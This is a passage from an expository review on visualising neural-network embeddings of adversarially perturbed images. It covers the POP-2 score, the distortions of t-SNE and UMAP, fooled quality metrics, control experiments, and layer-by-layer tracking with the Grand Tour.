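The method does work on other data. umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with UMAP*, a tutorial for the software that Steinberg and Munro used, fits UMAP on three-quarters of a set of handwritten digits, then places the remaining quarter in the fitted projection. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the plotted positions correctly labels 98.4% of the newly placed digits. The tutorial assumes that the new data have the same overall distribution as the old, and it recommends parametric UMAP when that assumption fails.

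Perturbed embeddings may well violate that assumption, but this hardly explains a near-random result for BIM. UMAP starts each new point at the average position of its nearest neighbours among the fitted points. If most of a BIM embedding's neighbours belong to the predicted class, as the high scores of the other methods suggest, its point should start in or near that class's cluster.

A software fault may have contributed. Lightrun's *transform function changes the embedding_*, a copy of a bug report, describes how the fitted points moved whenever the new data had exactly as many rows as the original data. A reply confirms the problem and says it does not occur when the row counts differ. The umap-learn test files that Debian distributes include a check for it. Steinberg and Munro fitted UMAP on 9,276 clean embeddings and then projected 9,276 perturbed ones, which would trigger the fault,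 but it is unknown whether their version of the software had it. Projecting the perturbed embeddings in two batches would avoid the problem. Until someone repeats the experiment that way, the bottom row of the table is weak evidence against out-of-sample UMAP.

### Patterns by class and by attack

To compare classes, Steinberg and Munro used UMAP to plot FGSM-perturbed airplanes, automobiles and birds. The perturbed airplanes gather between the airplane and bird clusters. Many of the perturbed automobiles fill the truck cluster fairly evenly, so their positions alone would not distinguish them from clean trucks. The perturbed birds spread most widely of the three. This may be because automobiles clearly resemble only one of the other nine classes, while birds resemble several other animals as well as airplanes.

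The airplanes between the two clusters are harder to interpret than the automobiles among the trucks, because in a sparse region a small shift in the layout can change which clean point is nearest. An average over all perturbed images does not show how often this happens.

To compare attacks, Steinberg and Munro switched to out-of-sample parametric UMAP and plotted the airplanes perturbed by each of the three attacks over the same clean layout. FGSM and BIM both moved some airplanes into the ship cluster, but the FGSM points were at its far left and the BIM points at its far right. Although the two attacks used the same budget and often gave the same wrong label, they apparently produced different kinds of embedding within the new class. POP-2 cannot detect this difference because a match counts the same anywhere in the cluster.

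Most CW points lay just outside the airplane cluster, which Steinberg and Munro thought might reflect how small the CW perturbations are. A noticeable share lay above the cluster, in an area with few clean points and few airplanes perturbed by FGSM or BIM. The CW plot's score of only 0.263 makes it look much less reliable than the other two, though the attack itself can also cause a low score.

### Why CW can score low on a perfect plot

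Steinberg and Munro ran CW with the default settings of CleverHans, an attack library. Its documentation, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), lists Carlini and Wagner's $\kappa$, the required lead in class score, as the confidence setting. At the default of zero, the perturbed images generally lie close to the decision boundary, according to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022).

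The distance formula for hyperplanes shows how close a perturbed embedding can be to the decision boundary. If the bird logit exceeds the airplane logit by 0.02 and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 2, the perturbed embedding is 0.01 past the airplane–bird hyperplane. With $\kappa = 5$, the embedding would be at least 2.5 past the hyperplane.

A point that has barely crossed the boundary can easily have a nearest clean neighbour from its old class. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, so that a plot can show them without any loss. The network predicts airplane if the first number is below 5 and bird if it is above 5. The clean airplanes are at (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 2), and the clean birds are at (8, 2), (9, 1) and (9, 3). Two attacks start from the airplane at (4, 2):

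| Attack | Perturbed embedding | Predicted class | Distance to nearest clean airplane | Distance to nearest clean bird | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | (5.1, 2) | bird | 1.1 | 2.9 | no |
| BIM | (8.5, 2) | bird | 4.5 | 0.5 | yes |

CW scores 0 and BIM scores 1 on the same plot, which reproduces every embedding exactly.

The nearest airplane to the CW point is the attacked image's own clean original. This is a built-in disadvantage for CW, because the clean set contains the original of every attacked image, and after a successful attack the original always has the wrong class for a match. A perturbed point that stays closer to its original than to any clean point of the new class therefore counts as a miss. Excluding each image's own original from the search would remove this effect, but the CW point in the example would still miss if there were another clean airplane at (4, 3),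 only 1.5 away.

Steinberg and Munro considered using the nearest class mean instead of the nearest neighbour, but decided against it because a class can form several clusters in a plot, or clusters of uneven size and shape. Using class means would not have helped here either, because the means are at about (2.3, 2.3) for airplanes and (8.7, 2) for birds, and the CW point is still closer to the airplane mean.

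A bad plot can also score well. A plot could place every image, clean or perturbed, at one of just ten positions, one for each predicted class. It would get a perfect POP-2 score of 1 but show nothing about distances, margins or the layout of the classes. A BIM score of 0.995 is good evidence that perturbed points lie nearest to clean points of the right class, but not that the gaps between clusters, or any line a reader might draw through them, are accurate.

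### The missing score for unprojected embeddings

Scoring the embeddings without projecting them would show whether the attack or the projection causes CW's low scores. Steinberg and Munro defined their score for any number of dimensions, so the same algorithm can find each perturbed embedding's nearest clean neighbour among the original 512-dimensional embeddings. Their results table doesn't include scores for the unprojected embeddings.

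If this score were 0.9 for CW, most CW embeddings would have a nearest clean neighbour from their new class, and every projection in the table would have lost that relation for more than half of the images. A score of 0.35 would suggest that UMAP's 0.347 reflects the embeddings themselves. If the score were 0.2, t-SNE's 0.214 would be closer to it than UMAP's 0.347, and t-SNE should rank above UMAP for CW.

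The averages could be equal even if the results for individual images differ. A stricter test would check whether each image's nearest clean neighbour in the plane belongs to the same class as its nearest clean neighbour among the embeddings. This would measure the projection directly, without assuming that the neighbour's class should match the network's prediction.

Other experiments offer partial substitutes. In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Steinberg and Munro measured displacement without projection, on a nearly identical network with nearly identical attacks. They divided each displacement by the average distance between clean images at the same layer and included only successful attacks. CW changed the network's internal representations least of the three attacks. They also saw a noticeable jump for CW at the last step, from probabilities to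 the label, as one would expect if two classes were almost tied. A small displacement makes a neighbour from the original class more likely, but they did not count neighbours.

Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, took the training embeddings nearest to each perturbed one, from the original and predicted classes only, and counted how many belonged to each class. In their CIFAR-10 network, PGD left almost no neighbours from the original class after several layers. With CW, perturbed images often had more neighbours from the original class than from the predicted one, even near the last hidden layer. This is the closest available evidence that CW's low scores reflect the embeddings, although their network was smaller and less accurate (87.2%), and comparing two classes is easier than comparing ten.

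Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, found a similar contrast between attacks. Their method classifies an image by the labels of its 75 nearest training images at each of several layers, instead of using the network's output. For CW with $\kappa = 0$, it recovered the correct class for 94.4% of handwritten digits, 80.5% of house numbers and 74.5% of traffic signs. For BIM, the figures were 16.8%, 17.9% and 13.6%. The attacked images came from the test set, so their originals were not among the neighbours and cannot explain the difference. However, the method pools neighbours from several layers, and perturbed images still resemble their original class in the early layers, so the penultimate layer alone would probably give lower figures for CW.

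One result seems to conflict with this. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, labelled each image at every layer by its five nearest neighbours at that layer, and found that CW images tend to switch class in the last layers. But on CIFAR-10 they used $\kappa = 5$, which forces the embedding well past the boundary. On MNIST they used $\kappa = 0$ and still saw late switches, but their last layers included the network's output, where a successful attack must change the label anyway.

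The evidence suggests that many CW embeddings really do have clean neighbours from their old class, but no one has measured how much of the low score this explains. Running CW with several values of $\kappa$ would help test this. If POP-2 rose steadily with $\kappa$ with the projection method fixed, distance from the boundary would be the main cause.

### Plots and scores since 2021

Steinberg and Munro suggested using either a more suitable score or a more suitable projection for CW. They did not return to POP-2 in their follow-up, and no later study appears to have adopted or revised it.

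Many researchers still plot penultimate-layer embeddings without scoring the result. For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses UMAP to inspect misclassified and possibly mislabelled images. It describes this as a qualitative tool and warns that UMAP does not necessarily preserve global distances. *First line of defense* (2024) plots 300 perturbed test images over coloured class regions and judges the plot by whether each point's colour matches its background.

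Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, call out-of-sample projection widely accepted and apply it across networks. They fit UMAP on one network's embeddings and use it to place another's, after padding the shorter embeddings with zeros. They score the overlap between the two sets of points with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Sometimes the second network's points formed a tight clump, which Dale and colleagues attributed to the whole set having found only a few neighbours among the first network's embeddings. A compact group of newly placed points can therefore be a sign that the projection has failed, even though it looks like a well-defined class.

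## When clusters, gaps and distances in the plot mislead

When a t-SNE or UMAP plot of clean and perturbed embeddings shows separate groups of points, that is some evidence that the embeddings themselves form separate groups. The plot gives very little evidence that a wide gap between two groups means a large margin, or that a long arrow from a clean point to its perturbed version means a large displacement. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* after comparing earlier evaluations. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, the density of clusters or how well classes separate.

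### Groups that look too separate

t-SNE generally draws classes apart when their embeddings are far apart. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that it recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. But clear clusters in a t-SNE plot can also come from data with hardly any separation, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

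Their proof rests on the formula for the neighbour probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between embeddings $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ is the width of the bell curve around $i$, the probability that $i$ picks $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator in t-SNE's probabilities by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the layouts that t-SNE can converge to stay the same.

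Suppose embeddings are 1 apart within a class and 3 apart between classes. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes these distances 10.05 and 10.44, so embeddings in the other class are only 4% farther away than those in the same class. The silhouette score measures this separation as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ for each point, where $a$ is the average distance to the point's own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but t-SNE still produces the same plot.

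Bergam and colleagues proved that every clustered dataset has "impostors", which are datasets with silhouette scores arbitrarily close to zero but the same t-SNE layouts as the original at every perplexity. They built one from gene measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from that of the real data.

Data close to an impostor can arise naturally, because independent variation in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plot looked much the same. Variation in the many embedding dimensions that do not affect the label could therefore make the classes less distinct in the embedding while the plot still shows them clearly separated. This can be useful, since t-SNE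 filters out noise that would otherwise hide real classes. An impostor also keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so the plot correctly shows which embeddings are nearest and exaggerates only how strongly the groups separate.

In other cases, t-SNE draws groups that do not exist. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, scattered 3,000 points at random over a nearly flat square. PCA reproduced the square, while t-SNE at a common perplexity of 30 produced clusters with empty regions between them. To measure the distortion, they divided each plot into triangles with plotted points as corners and compared each triangle's relative area with that of the same three points in the original data. The resulting Warping Index, which runs from 0 (no distortion) to 1, was 0.001 for PCA and 0.776 for t-SNE.

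UMAP has a similar weakness. Its link weights depend on how much farther a neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding the same amount to every distance leaves the weights unchanged. When Bergam and colleagues gave UMAP the cell data and the impostor, it produced clear clusters for both, though in different positions. According to *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster, t-SNE and UMAP differ mainly in how they place the points, not in how they model neighbours. A t-SNE plot and a UMAP plot that agree are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

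Projection can also cause the opposite error, splitting one class into several groups. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ran t-SNE on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, each cluster broke into many small groups. At 68, the three clusters were clearly separated, and at 149, most of the attraction was between points of different clusters. They also ran UMAP twice with the same default settings on 19,029 fibre paths from eight bundles. In one plot, one bundle appeared as two groups with another bundle between them, and in the other plot it appeared as one group.

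Perturbed embeddings can also change how the clean ones appear when both are fitted together. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. Because there were so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most others. It took up much of their neighbour probability, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. One such point had less effect on UMAP, but several changed the shapes of its clusters. An attack that moves many embeddings to the middle of the data might have the same effect.

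Draganov and Dohn show that the effect of extra points on a UMAP layout can be hard to predict. Adding 10 or 20 points on the surface of a rolled-up sheet changed the layout considerably, although the shape of the data stayed the same. Adding a line of points at right angles to a flat sheet changed the shape of the data but hardly affected the layout.

### Gaps that do not measure the margin

The width of a gap says little about distance because both objectives stop distinguishing between distances once two embeddings are far enough apart. In UMAP's objective, a pair without a link has $\mu_{ij} = 0$, which leaves only

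$$\log \frac{1}{1 - \nu_{ij}}$$

The repulsion term depends only on the plotted positions, so two unlinked embeddings repel each other in the same way whether they were 10 or 100 apart before projection. In t-SNE, with a Gaussian of width 1, a distance of 10 gives a weight of $e^{-50}$, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and a distance of 100 gives an even smaller one, so both are effectively zero. The width of the gap therefore depends on the balance of attraction and repulsion across the whole plot, and on the starting positions and settings.

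The arrangement of the clusters is unreliable for the same reason. In the t-SNE plot of CIFAR-10 in *Panda or Gibbon?*, birds lie close to automobiles, which the article describes as surprising. In Steinberg and Munro's UMAP plots, vehicles and animals lie on opposite sides. The two networks differ, so the comparison cannot show which layout is more accurate, but neither the t-SNE nor the UMAP objective prevents a misleading layout.

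The margin depends on where the decision boundary lies, so even an exact distance between two groups doesn't determine it. Suppose airplanes lie at 0 and birds at 10 along the direction that separates them. Airplanes have a margin of 5 if the decision boundary in embedding space is at 5, but only 1 if it is at 1. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so t-SNE and UMAP would show the same gap. Half the gap can be read as the margin only if the boundary lies halfway, as it does under complete neural collapse, and the plot preserves the distance.

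A gap in the plot shows only that no plotted image has an embedding there. Perturbed images may well fall in the gap, as many of Steinberg and Munro's airplane images did.

A plot aligned with the weight difference $w_i - w_j$ correctly shows the distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$. If the projection is orthogonal and both axes have the same scale, each point is as far from the plotted boundary line as its embedding is from the hyperplane. A point's margin may still depend on another class.

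### Arrows that do not measure displacement

t-SNE and UMAP position a point according to its neighbours, so an arrow mostly reflects how far the set of neighbours changed. Take two tight classes of equal size on a line, A at 0 and B at 10, and keep the width of t-SNE's bell curve at 1 for simplicity. An embedding at 4.8 is 4.8 from A and 5.2 from B, so its neighbour probabilities favour A by a factor of $e^{(5.2^2 - 4.8^2)/2} = e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1.

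| Move among embeddings | Displacement | Probability of picking a neighbour in A, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 100% | 99.995% |
| 4.8 to 5.2 | 0.4 | 88% | 12% |

The first move is ten times longer than the second but would probably leave the point in A's group, while the second could carry it across the whole gap. If the decision boundary lies at 5, the second move also changes the label. A long arrow may therefore be a fair sign that the class has changed, even though it measures displacement poorly.

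Very large displacements can almost vanish from a t-SNE plot. Each embedding's neighbour probabilities add up to one however far away the neighbours are, so t-SNE pulls an extreme outlier towards some of the other points about as strongly as it pulls an ordinary embedding. Bergam and colleagues proved that, with many points, no finished t-SNE layout can separate one point from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, they seldom saw a separation above 0.2 times that width.

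They also plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the frauds from the other records, but t-SNE mixed them together. This is a reason to doubt that t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers, as Jeon and colleagues suggest. The proof does not cover UMAP, but UMAP gives the link to the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is, which should have a similar effect. So an attack could move an embedding far from all clean ones, and the plot might still show it at the edge of a cluster.

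PCA gives a guarantee in one direction. For a clean embedding $h$ and its perturbed version $h'$, placed with the same two perpendicular directions $W$ and without rescaling the axes,

$$\| W^\top (h' - h) \| \le \| h' - h \|$$

A PCA arrow is never longer than the displacement it represents, so a long arrow means the embedding moved at least that far. A short arrow doesn't rule out a large displacement, because the embedding may have moved in a direction that PCA discarded.

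### What readers take from these plots

Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to plot what a network has learned. The usual aim is to check that the network extracts useful features, on the assumption that a better network will show better-separated classes.

To challenge this assumption, Draganov and Dohn trained an 11-layer network on MNIST with a low learning rate and plotted the embeddings from its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The network was more than 90% accurate at three stages and only about 70% accurate at the fourth. They asked colleagues to pick out the worst of the four, and about half the answers were right. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the plots carried some information, but readers often missed a difference of more than 20 percentage points. The one-half figure is rough because the test was informal and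 Draganov and Dohn do not report how many people took part.

The closest evidence on plots of attacks comes from *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023), which presents an interactive teaching tool called AdvEx. The tool plots CIFAR-10 embeddings. When the user raises the perturbation budget, an animation moves every point from its old position to its new one and changes its colour if the predicted class changes. Twelve people who knew some machine learning but little about attacks used AdvEx to study FGSM. The study excluded two of them for low scores on basic questions. The other ten answered 50% of the questions on attacks correctly beforehand and 93% afterwards.

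These scores show that people learned about attacks, but not that they read the plots correctly, because AdvEx also displays accuracy charts, the images themselves and a step-by-step explanation of the attack, and the study had no comparison group. The comments are better evidence of what people saw in the plots. One learner enjoyed watching the points move as he adjusted the slider. In a second study with seven experts, three valued the plots for showing how embeddings move from their original positions, and two said that a robust model's embeddings barely change under attack.

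*Panda or Gibbon?*, an article that uses the same kind of display, teaches this reading. On an ordinarily trained network, FGSM moves the points sharply towards the centre of the t-SNE plot, and the article concludes that the attack has drastically altered the features. On an adversarially trained network the points barely move, and the article concludes that this network is more robust. Both conclusions may be true, but the article infers displacement from arrows in a t-SNE plot. It does warn that t-SNE results vary between runs and that the clusters may not match those in the original data.

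Both sources average each point's position over several runs to reduce the effect of chance, but averaging can also introduce error. If a perturbed point lands in the bird cluster in one run and in the ship cluster in another, its average position is somewhere between the two, where neither run put it. Layouts can also flip or rotate between runs, so averaging requires aligning them first, which neither source mentions. Averaging may therefore account for some of the movement towards the centre.

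Many researchers in other fields read such plots with as little caution. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual-analytics papers and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection method. Some of the 12 researchers they interviewed regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists often use projections to confirm what they already expect, which may lead to bias. A reader who expects perturbed airplanes to look like birds can easily find a plot that seems to show this. Many warnings have been published. Jeon, Lee and colleagues reviewed 133 papers on unreliable projections in *Unveiling High Dimensional Backstage*.

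### Quality scores that miss false patterns

Researchers often support a plot with a quality metric, a score for how well it preserves some property of the data. Four common ones compare each point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the plot with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the original data, or with its label:

- Trustworthiness falls when the plot shows false neighbours, meaning points that are close in the plot but not in the data.
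- Continuity falls when true neighbours are missing, meaning points that are close in the data but not in the plot.
- Neighbourhood hit is the share of a point's neighbours in the plot that have the same label as the point.
- The Jaccard measure divides the number of neighbours that the two sets share by the number of different points in both sets together. If the neighbours are {a, b, c} in the data and {b, c, d} in the plot, it is 2/4, or 0.5.

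All four average over the points and run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The usual formula for trustworthiness with $n$ points is

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in U_i} \big( r(i,j) - k \big)$$

where $U_i$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ when the other points are ordered by their original distance from $i$. A false neighbour thus costs more if it is really far down the list. Continuity uses the same formula with plot and data exchanged. (POP-2 resembles neighbourhood hit with $k = 1$, but uses the predicted class and counts only clean neighbours.)

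Because these metrics use ranks and labels, they cannot detect the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues proved. Their impostor has the same order of neighbours and the same plot as the original data, so it gets the same four scores. The t-SNE plot of the random square also scored well, with a trustworthiness of 0.9999 despite all its false gaps.

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, set out to produce bad plots that score well on quality metrics. Starting from an ordinary projection, they trained one neural network to predict each point's score on a chosen metric from its original data and its position in the plot. They then trained a second network to place the points so that the predicted scores rose. For the first ten passes through the data, this network was also trained to imitate the original projection. After that it could move the points freely,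 as long as a third network could still reconstruct the data from the plot. Many of the resulting plots were obviously degenerate, with points piled up along the edges. A few steps of a standard graph-drawing algorithm then spread the points into more believable shapes, such as rings and dumbbells, that had no basis in the data.

The table gives some of the scores before and after the networks altered the projection, but without the graph-drawing step. MDS tries to preserve all pairwise distances, and Isomap does the same with distances measured along a neighbour graph. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

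| Metric they tried to fool | Original projection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Isomap, MNIST | 0.763 | 0.910 |
| Trustworthiness | t-SNE, MNIST | 0.951 | 0.935 |
| Continuity | t-SNE, MNIST | 0.934 | 0.886 |
| Neighbourhood hit | Isomap, MNIST | 0.419 | 0.614 |
| Neighbourhood hit | t-SNE, MNIST | 0.855 | 0.623 |
| Jaccard | MDS, Fashion-MNIST | 0.143 | 0.243 |

When the original plot had a mediocre score, the method could raise it considerably. It rarely matched a good t-SNE plot on neighbourhood hit, but the trustworthiness of the altered t-SNE plot was only 0.016 lower. The graph-drawing step usually changed the scores little. After that step, the Isomap plot in the first row had a trustworthiness between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the version, which was still higher than at the start.

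Some metrics were less likely than others to give a bad plot a good score, but none identified the bad plots reliably. In the altered t-SNE plot with a trustworthiness of 0.935, the share of points closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other fell from 0.804 to 0.515. Across 480 experiments, Machado and colleagues found that metrics based on neighbours tended to rise together while metrics based on distances fell, and they therefore recommend reporting both kinds.

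They think an ordinary projection is unlikely to end up in this state by accident, though it could. The random square shows that a standard t-SNE run can produce false gaps and still score almost perfectly, even when nobody is trying to fool the metric. A high score therefore does not confirm the patterns in a plot, though a low score is a good reason to discard one.

### Controls

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, advise against trusting any insight from a UMAP plot without an experiment to confirm it. For plots of attacks, three controls address most of the errors above and take little extra work.

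The first check is to repeat the projection with several random seeds and settings, and to show the individual plots instead of an average. If a class splits in one run and not in another, or if the perturbed points change sides, the pattern comes from the projection. But repetition cannot expose an exaggerated cluster, because an impostor dataset gives the same t-SNE plot as the original data at every perplexity. Van der Hoorn and colleagues instead check the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before placing any points. They measure what share of each point's attraction comes from its own class and how well connected the class is. The graph connected all members of the fibre bundle that UMAP split in one run, so the split was an error in placing the points.

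The second control is random noise of the same size as the perturbation. For FGSM, choosing the sign of each change at random gives noise with the same $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms, except where values would leave the valid range. For BIM and CW, researchers can shuffle each perturbation's values across the image, which also preserves both norms. They then run the noisy images through the same network and plot them with the same projection. If the noisy points move as far as the perturbed ones, long arrows are not evidence of an effect specific to the attack. If the noisy points stay close to their clean originals, the perturbation's direction matters, not just its size. Su and colleagues found that noise hardly disturbed their collapsed clusters, which suggests that noisy points would stay close in many networks, but each plot needs its own comparison because the projection also affects the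 arrows. AdvEx did not include this comparison, although You and colleagues mention Gaussian noise as a possible extension.

Researchers can also use noise to test the projection separately from the network. For each image, they shift the clean embedding in a random direction by the same distance that the attack moved it, and plot the result. The two shifts are equally long in the embedding space, so any difference in the length of their plotted arrows comes from their directions and how the projection handles them.

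The third control is to measure the embeddings before projecting them: the displacement of each image, its margin before the attack, and the silhouette score of the classes. These calculations take little time compared with the attack. If an image's displacement is shorter than its margin, its label cannot have changed, however long its arrow is in the plot. Colouring the arrows by displacement would let readers see where the plot stretches or shrinks a movement, and a rank correlation between arrow length and displacement would show how far they can trust the arrows in general.

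## Following perturbed images through the layers, and whether they form a separate group

A plot of the penultimate layer shows where a perturbed image ends up, but not how it got there. The image is almost identical to its original at the input but gets a different label at the output, so their embeddings must diverge somewhere in between. Researchers look for that point by plotting or measuring the embeddings at every layer. The same data can show whether perturbed images are separate from all clean ones at some layer, in which case a detector could reject them.

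### The Grand Tour

t-SNE and UMAP are awkward for comparing layers, because each layer gets its own layout and a point may move only because the layout did. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, turned to an older linear method. The Grand Tour slowly rotates the data in all their dimensions and draws two coordinates at each moment:

$$u(t) = P \, R(t) \, h$$

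Here $h$ is the list of $n$ numbers at some layer, $R(t)$ is a rotation that changes smoothly with time, and $P$ keeps the first two coordinates. The resulting animation eventually passes through every possible two-dimensional view of the data.

At any moment, each of the $n$ axes has a position in the plane, and an image's point is the sum of these positions, weighted by the numbers in $h$. This is easiest to read after the softmax, where each axis stands for one class. An image with 100% for the digit 8 lies exactly at the 8 position, and an image with 50% each for 8 and 0 lies halfway between the two. Users can also drag the axes to build their own view. Li and colleagues dragged the axes for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST to the corners of a triangle. Most points lay along its edges, so the network usually divided its probability between two kinds of shoe rather than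 among all three. UMAP isolated the same three classes but did not show whether the network was confusing two of them or all three.

A linear projection has the advantage that if an embedding moves by $v$, its point moves by $P R(t) v$, whatever the other embeddings do. This is not true of t-SNE or UMAP. Li and colleagues trained a network on MNIST that did not recognise the digit 1 until the 14th pass through the data, or the digit 7 until the 21st. A linear view made both events obvious. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same passes, all the points moved, which hid the change in the newly recognised digit, and the plots kept changing after the network had begun to settle.

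Comparing two layers takes one more step, because a layer may turn the data without changing anything of interest. A layer that multiplies both of its two inputs by −1 rotates the data by 180 degrees and preserves every distance, yet a naive animation would send all the points through the origin. The singular value decomposition solves this. It splits the matrix $A$ of any linear layer into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation:

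$$A = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The Grand Tour already rotates the data, so it can absorb $U$ and $V$, and only the stretch $\Sigma$ appears as movement. With the layers aligned this way, Li and colleagues could trace the separation of shoes from other clothing back to the fifth layer.

They then used FGSM to alter 89 images of the digit 8 over many steps until the network classified them as 0. In the softmax output, the points for these images move from the 8 corner to the 0 corner. Some take a detour near the centre, and those images look noisier. In the class scores, before the softmax, the altered images stop near the boundary between the two classes. They lie closer to it than genuine 0s do and form a separate plane.

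These two views are compatible because softmax turns all large leads into probabilities close to 1. With two classes, a lead of 5 in the class score gives a probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 15 gives 99.99997%. Two images with these leads would be far apart in a plot of the scores but almost on top of each other in a plot of the probabilities. A plot of softmax outputs is therefore a poor way to judge how far a perturbed image has moved into its new class.

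The demonstration covers one pair of digits in one small network and does not measure distances. The method is also less convenient for larger layers, because a random plane in $n$ dimensions captures on average $2/n$ of the squared length of a displacement. This is a fifth for the ten class scores but 1/256 for an embedding of 512 numbers, where a typical arrow would be drawn at a sixteenth of its true length. Li and colleagues suggest first reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions with a nonlinear method, then touring the result. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) later presented a tool for comparing the layers of real-world networks in aligned views.

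### Where perturbed images leave their class

Pócoš and colleagues, whose neighbour counts suggested that many CW images stay close to their old class, made these counts at every hidden layer. They trained three networks: a fully connected one on MNIST with two hidden layers of 128 units, a small convolutional one on MNIST, and a deeper convolutional one on CIFAR-10. Besides PGD and CW, they ran an attack that keeps the sum of all changes small ($L_1$) and one of their own that changes as few pixels as possible ($L_0$). The attacks produced about 12,000 perturbed images per network.

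In the first layers, perturbed images usually had many neighbours from their correct class. Later changes depended on the attack. PGD images switched to neighbours from the predicted class after several layers in the fully connected and CIFAR-10 networks, but only at the very end in the convolutional MNIST network. With the $L_0$ attack, the predicted class eventually became the most common among the neighbours, by a small margin. $L_1$ images, much like CW images, often kept neighbours from their correct class almost to the end, so much of the shift to the predicted class happened in the final step.

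The choice of norm explains at most part of this, because the perturbations also differ in size. On CIFAR-10, the average PGD perturbation had an $L_2$ length of 1.46, and the average CW perturbation 0.21. A perturbation seven times as large can move the image further towards another class in the early layers.

Raw distances cannot be compared across layers with different numbers of dimensions, so Pócoš and colleagues devised a second measure. At each layer, they approximated a perturbed embedding by a weighted mixture of nearby training embeddings. They mixed the corresponding training images with the same weights and measured how far the blended image was from images of the correct and predicted classes. These distances are comparable across layers because they are all between images. In the fully connected network, the blended image moved gradually towards the predicted class. In the two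 convolutional networks, most of the shift came in the last few hidden layers.

Yun and Masukawa (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, start from a similar idea: perturbations often make the change in the representation grow sharply over a few consecutive layers. The convolutional networks fit this description, but the fully connected one does not. There is no single layer where perturbed images leave their class, so a plot of one layer chosen in advance can easily show them before they have left it.

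### Mixed in with the clean images

A perturbed airplane that lands among clean birds has moved away from its own class but is still among clean images. To test whether perturbed images also separate from clean ones, Pócoš and colleagues used UMAP to plot the test images and all the perturbed images at each hidden layer, with one colour for each attack.

The perturbed points lay among the test points on most layers of all three networks. They differed visibly only towards the last layers, most of all for PGD. As a comparison, Pócoš and colleagues added "rubbish" images, which are noise patterns adjusted until the network assigned them to a class with at least 95% confidence. These stayed apart from the test images on every layer, although towards the end they split into ten clusters, one per class. A network can therefore assign an image to a class with high confidence even if the image doesn't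 lie among the clean images of that class.

They then checked the plots against the embeddings before projection, using the soft nearest neighbour loss:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|h_i - h_k\|^2 / T}}$$

The sum runs over $b$ embeddings, and $g_i$ indicates whether embedding $i$ comes from a test image or an attacked one. An embedding's weight falls with its distance from $i$, at a rate set by the temperature $T$. The fraction is the share of the weight around $i$ that belongs to its own group. For two equally large groups, this share is about one half if they mix completely, giving a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and 1 if they are fully separate, giving a loss of 0. Pócoš and colleagues chose the $T$ that minimized the loss, which makes any separation as visible as possible.

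On MNIST, the measure matched the UMAP plots. Images from all four attacks were entangled with the test images, PGD images separated earliest, and the rubbish images were almost completely separate. As with the drift between classes, the separation was gradual in the fully connected network and confined to the last few layers in the convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, the search for $T$ was too unstable to check the UMAP plots this way.

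### Plotting the change instead of the position

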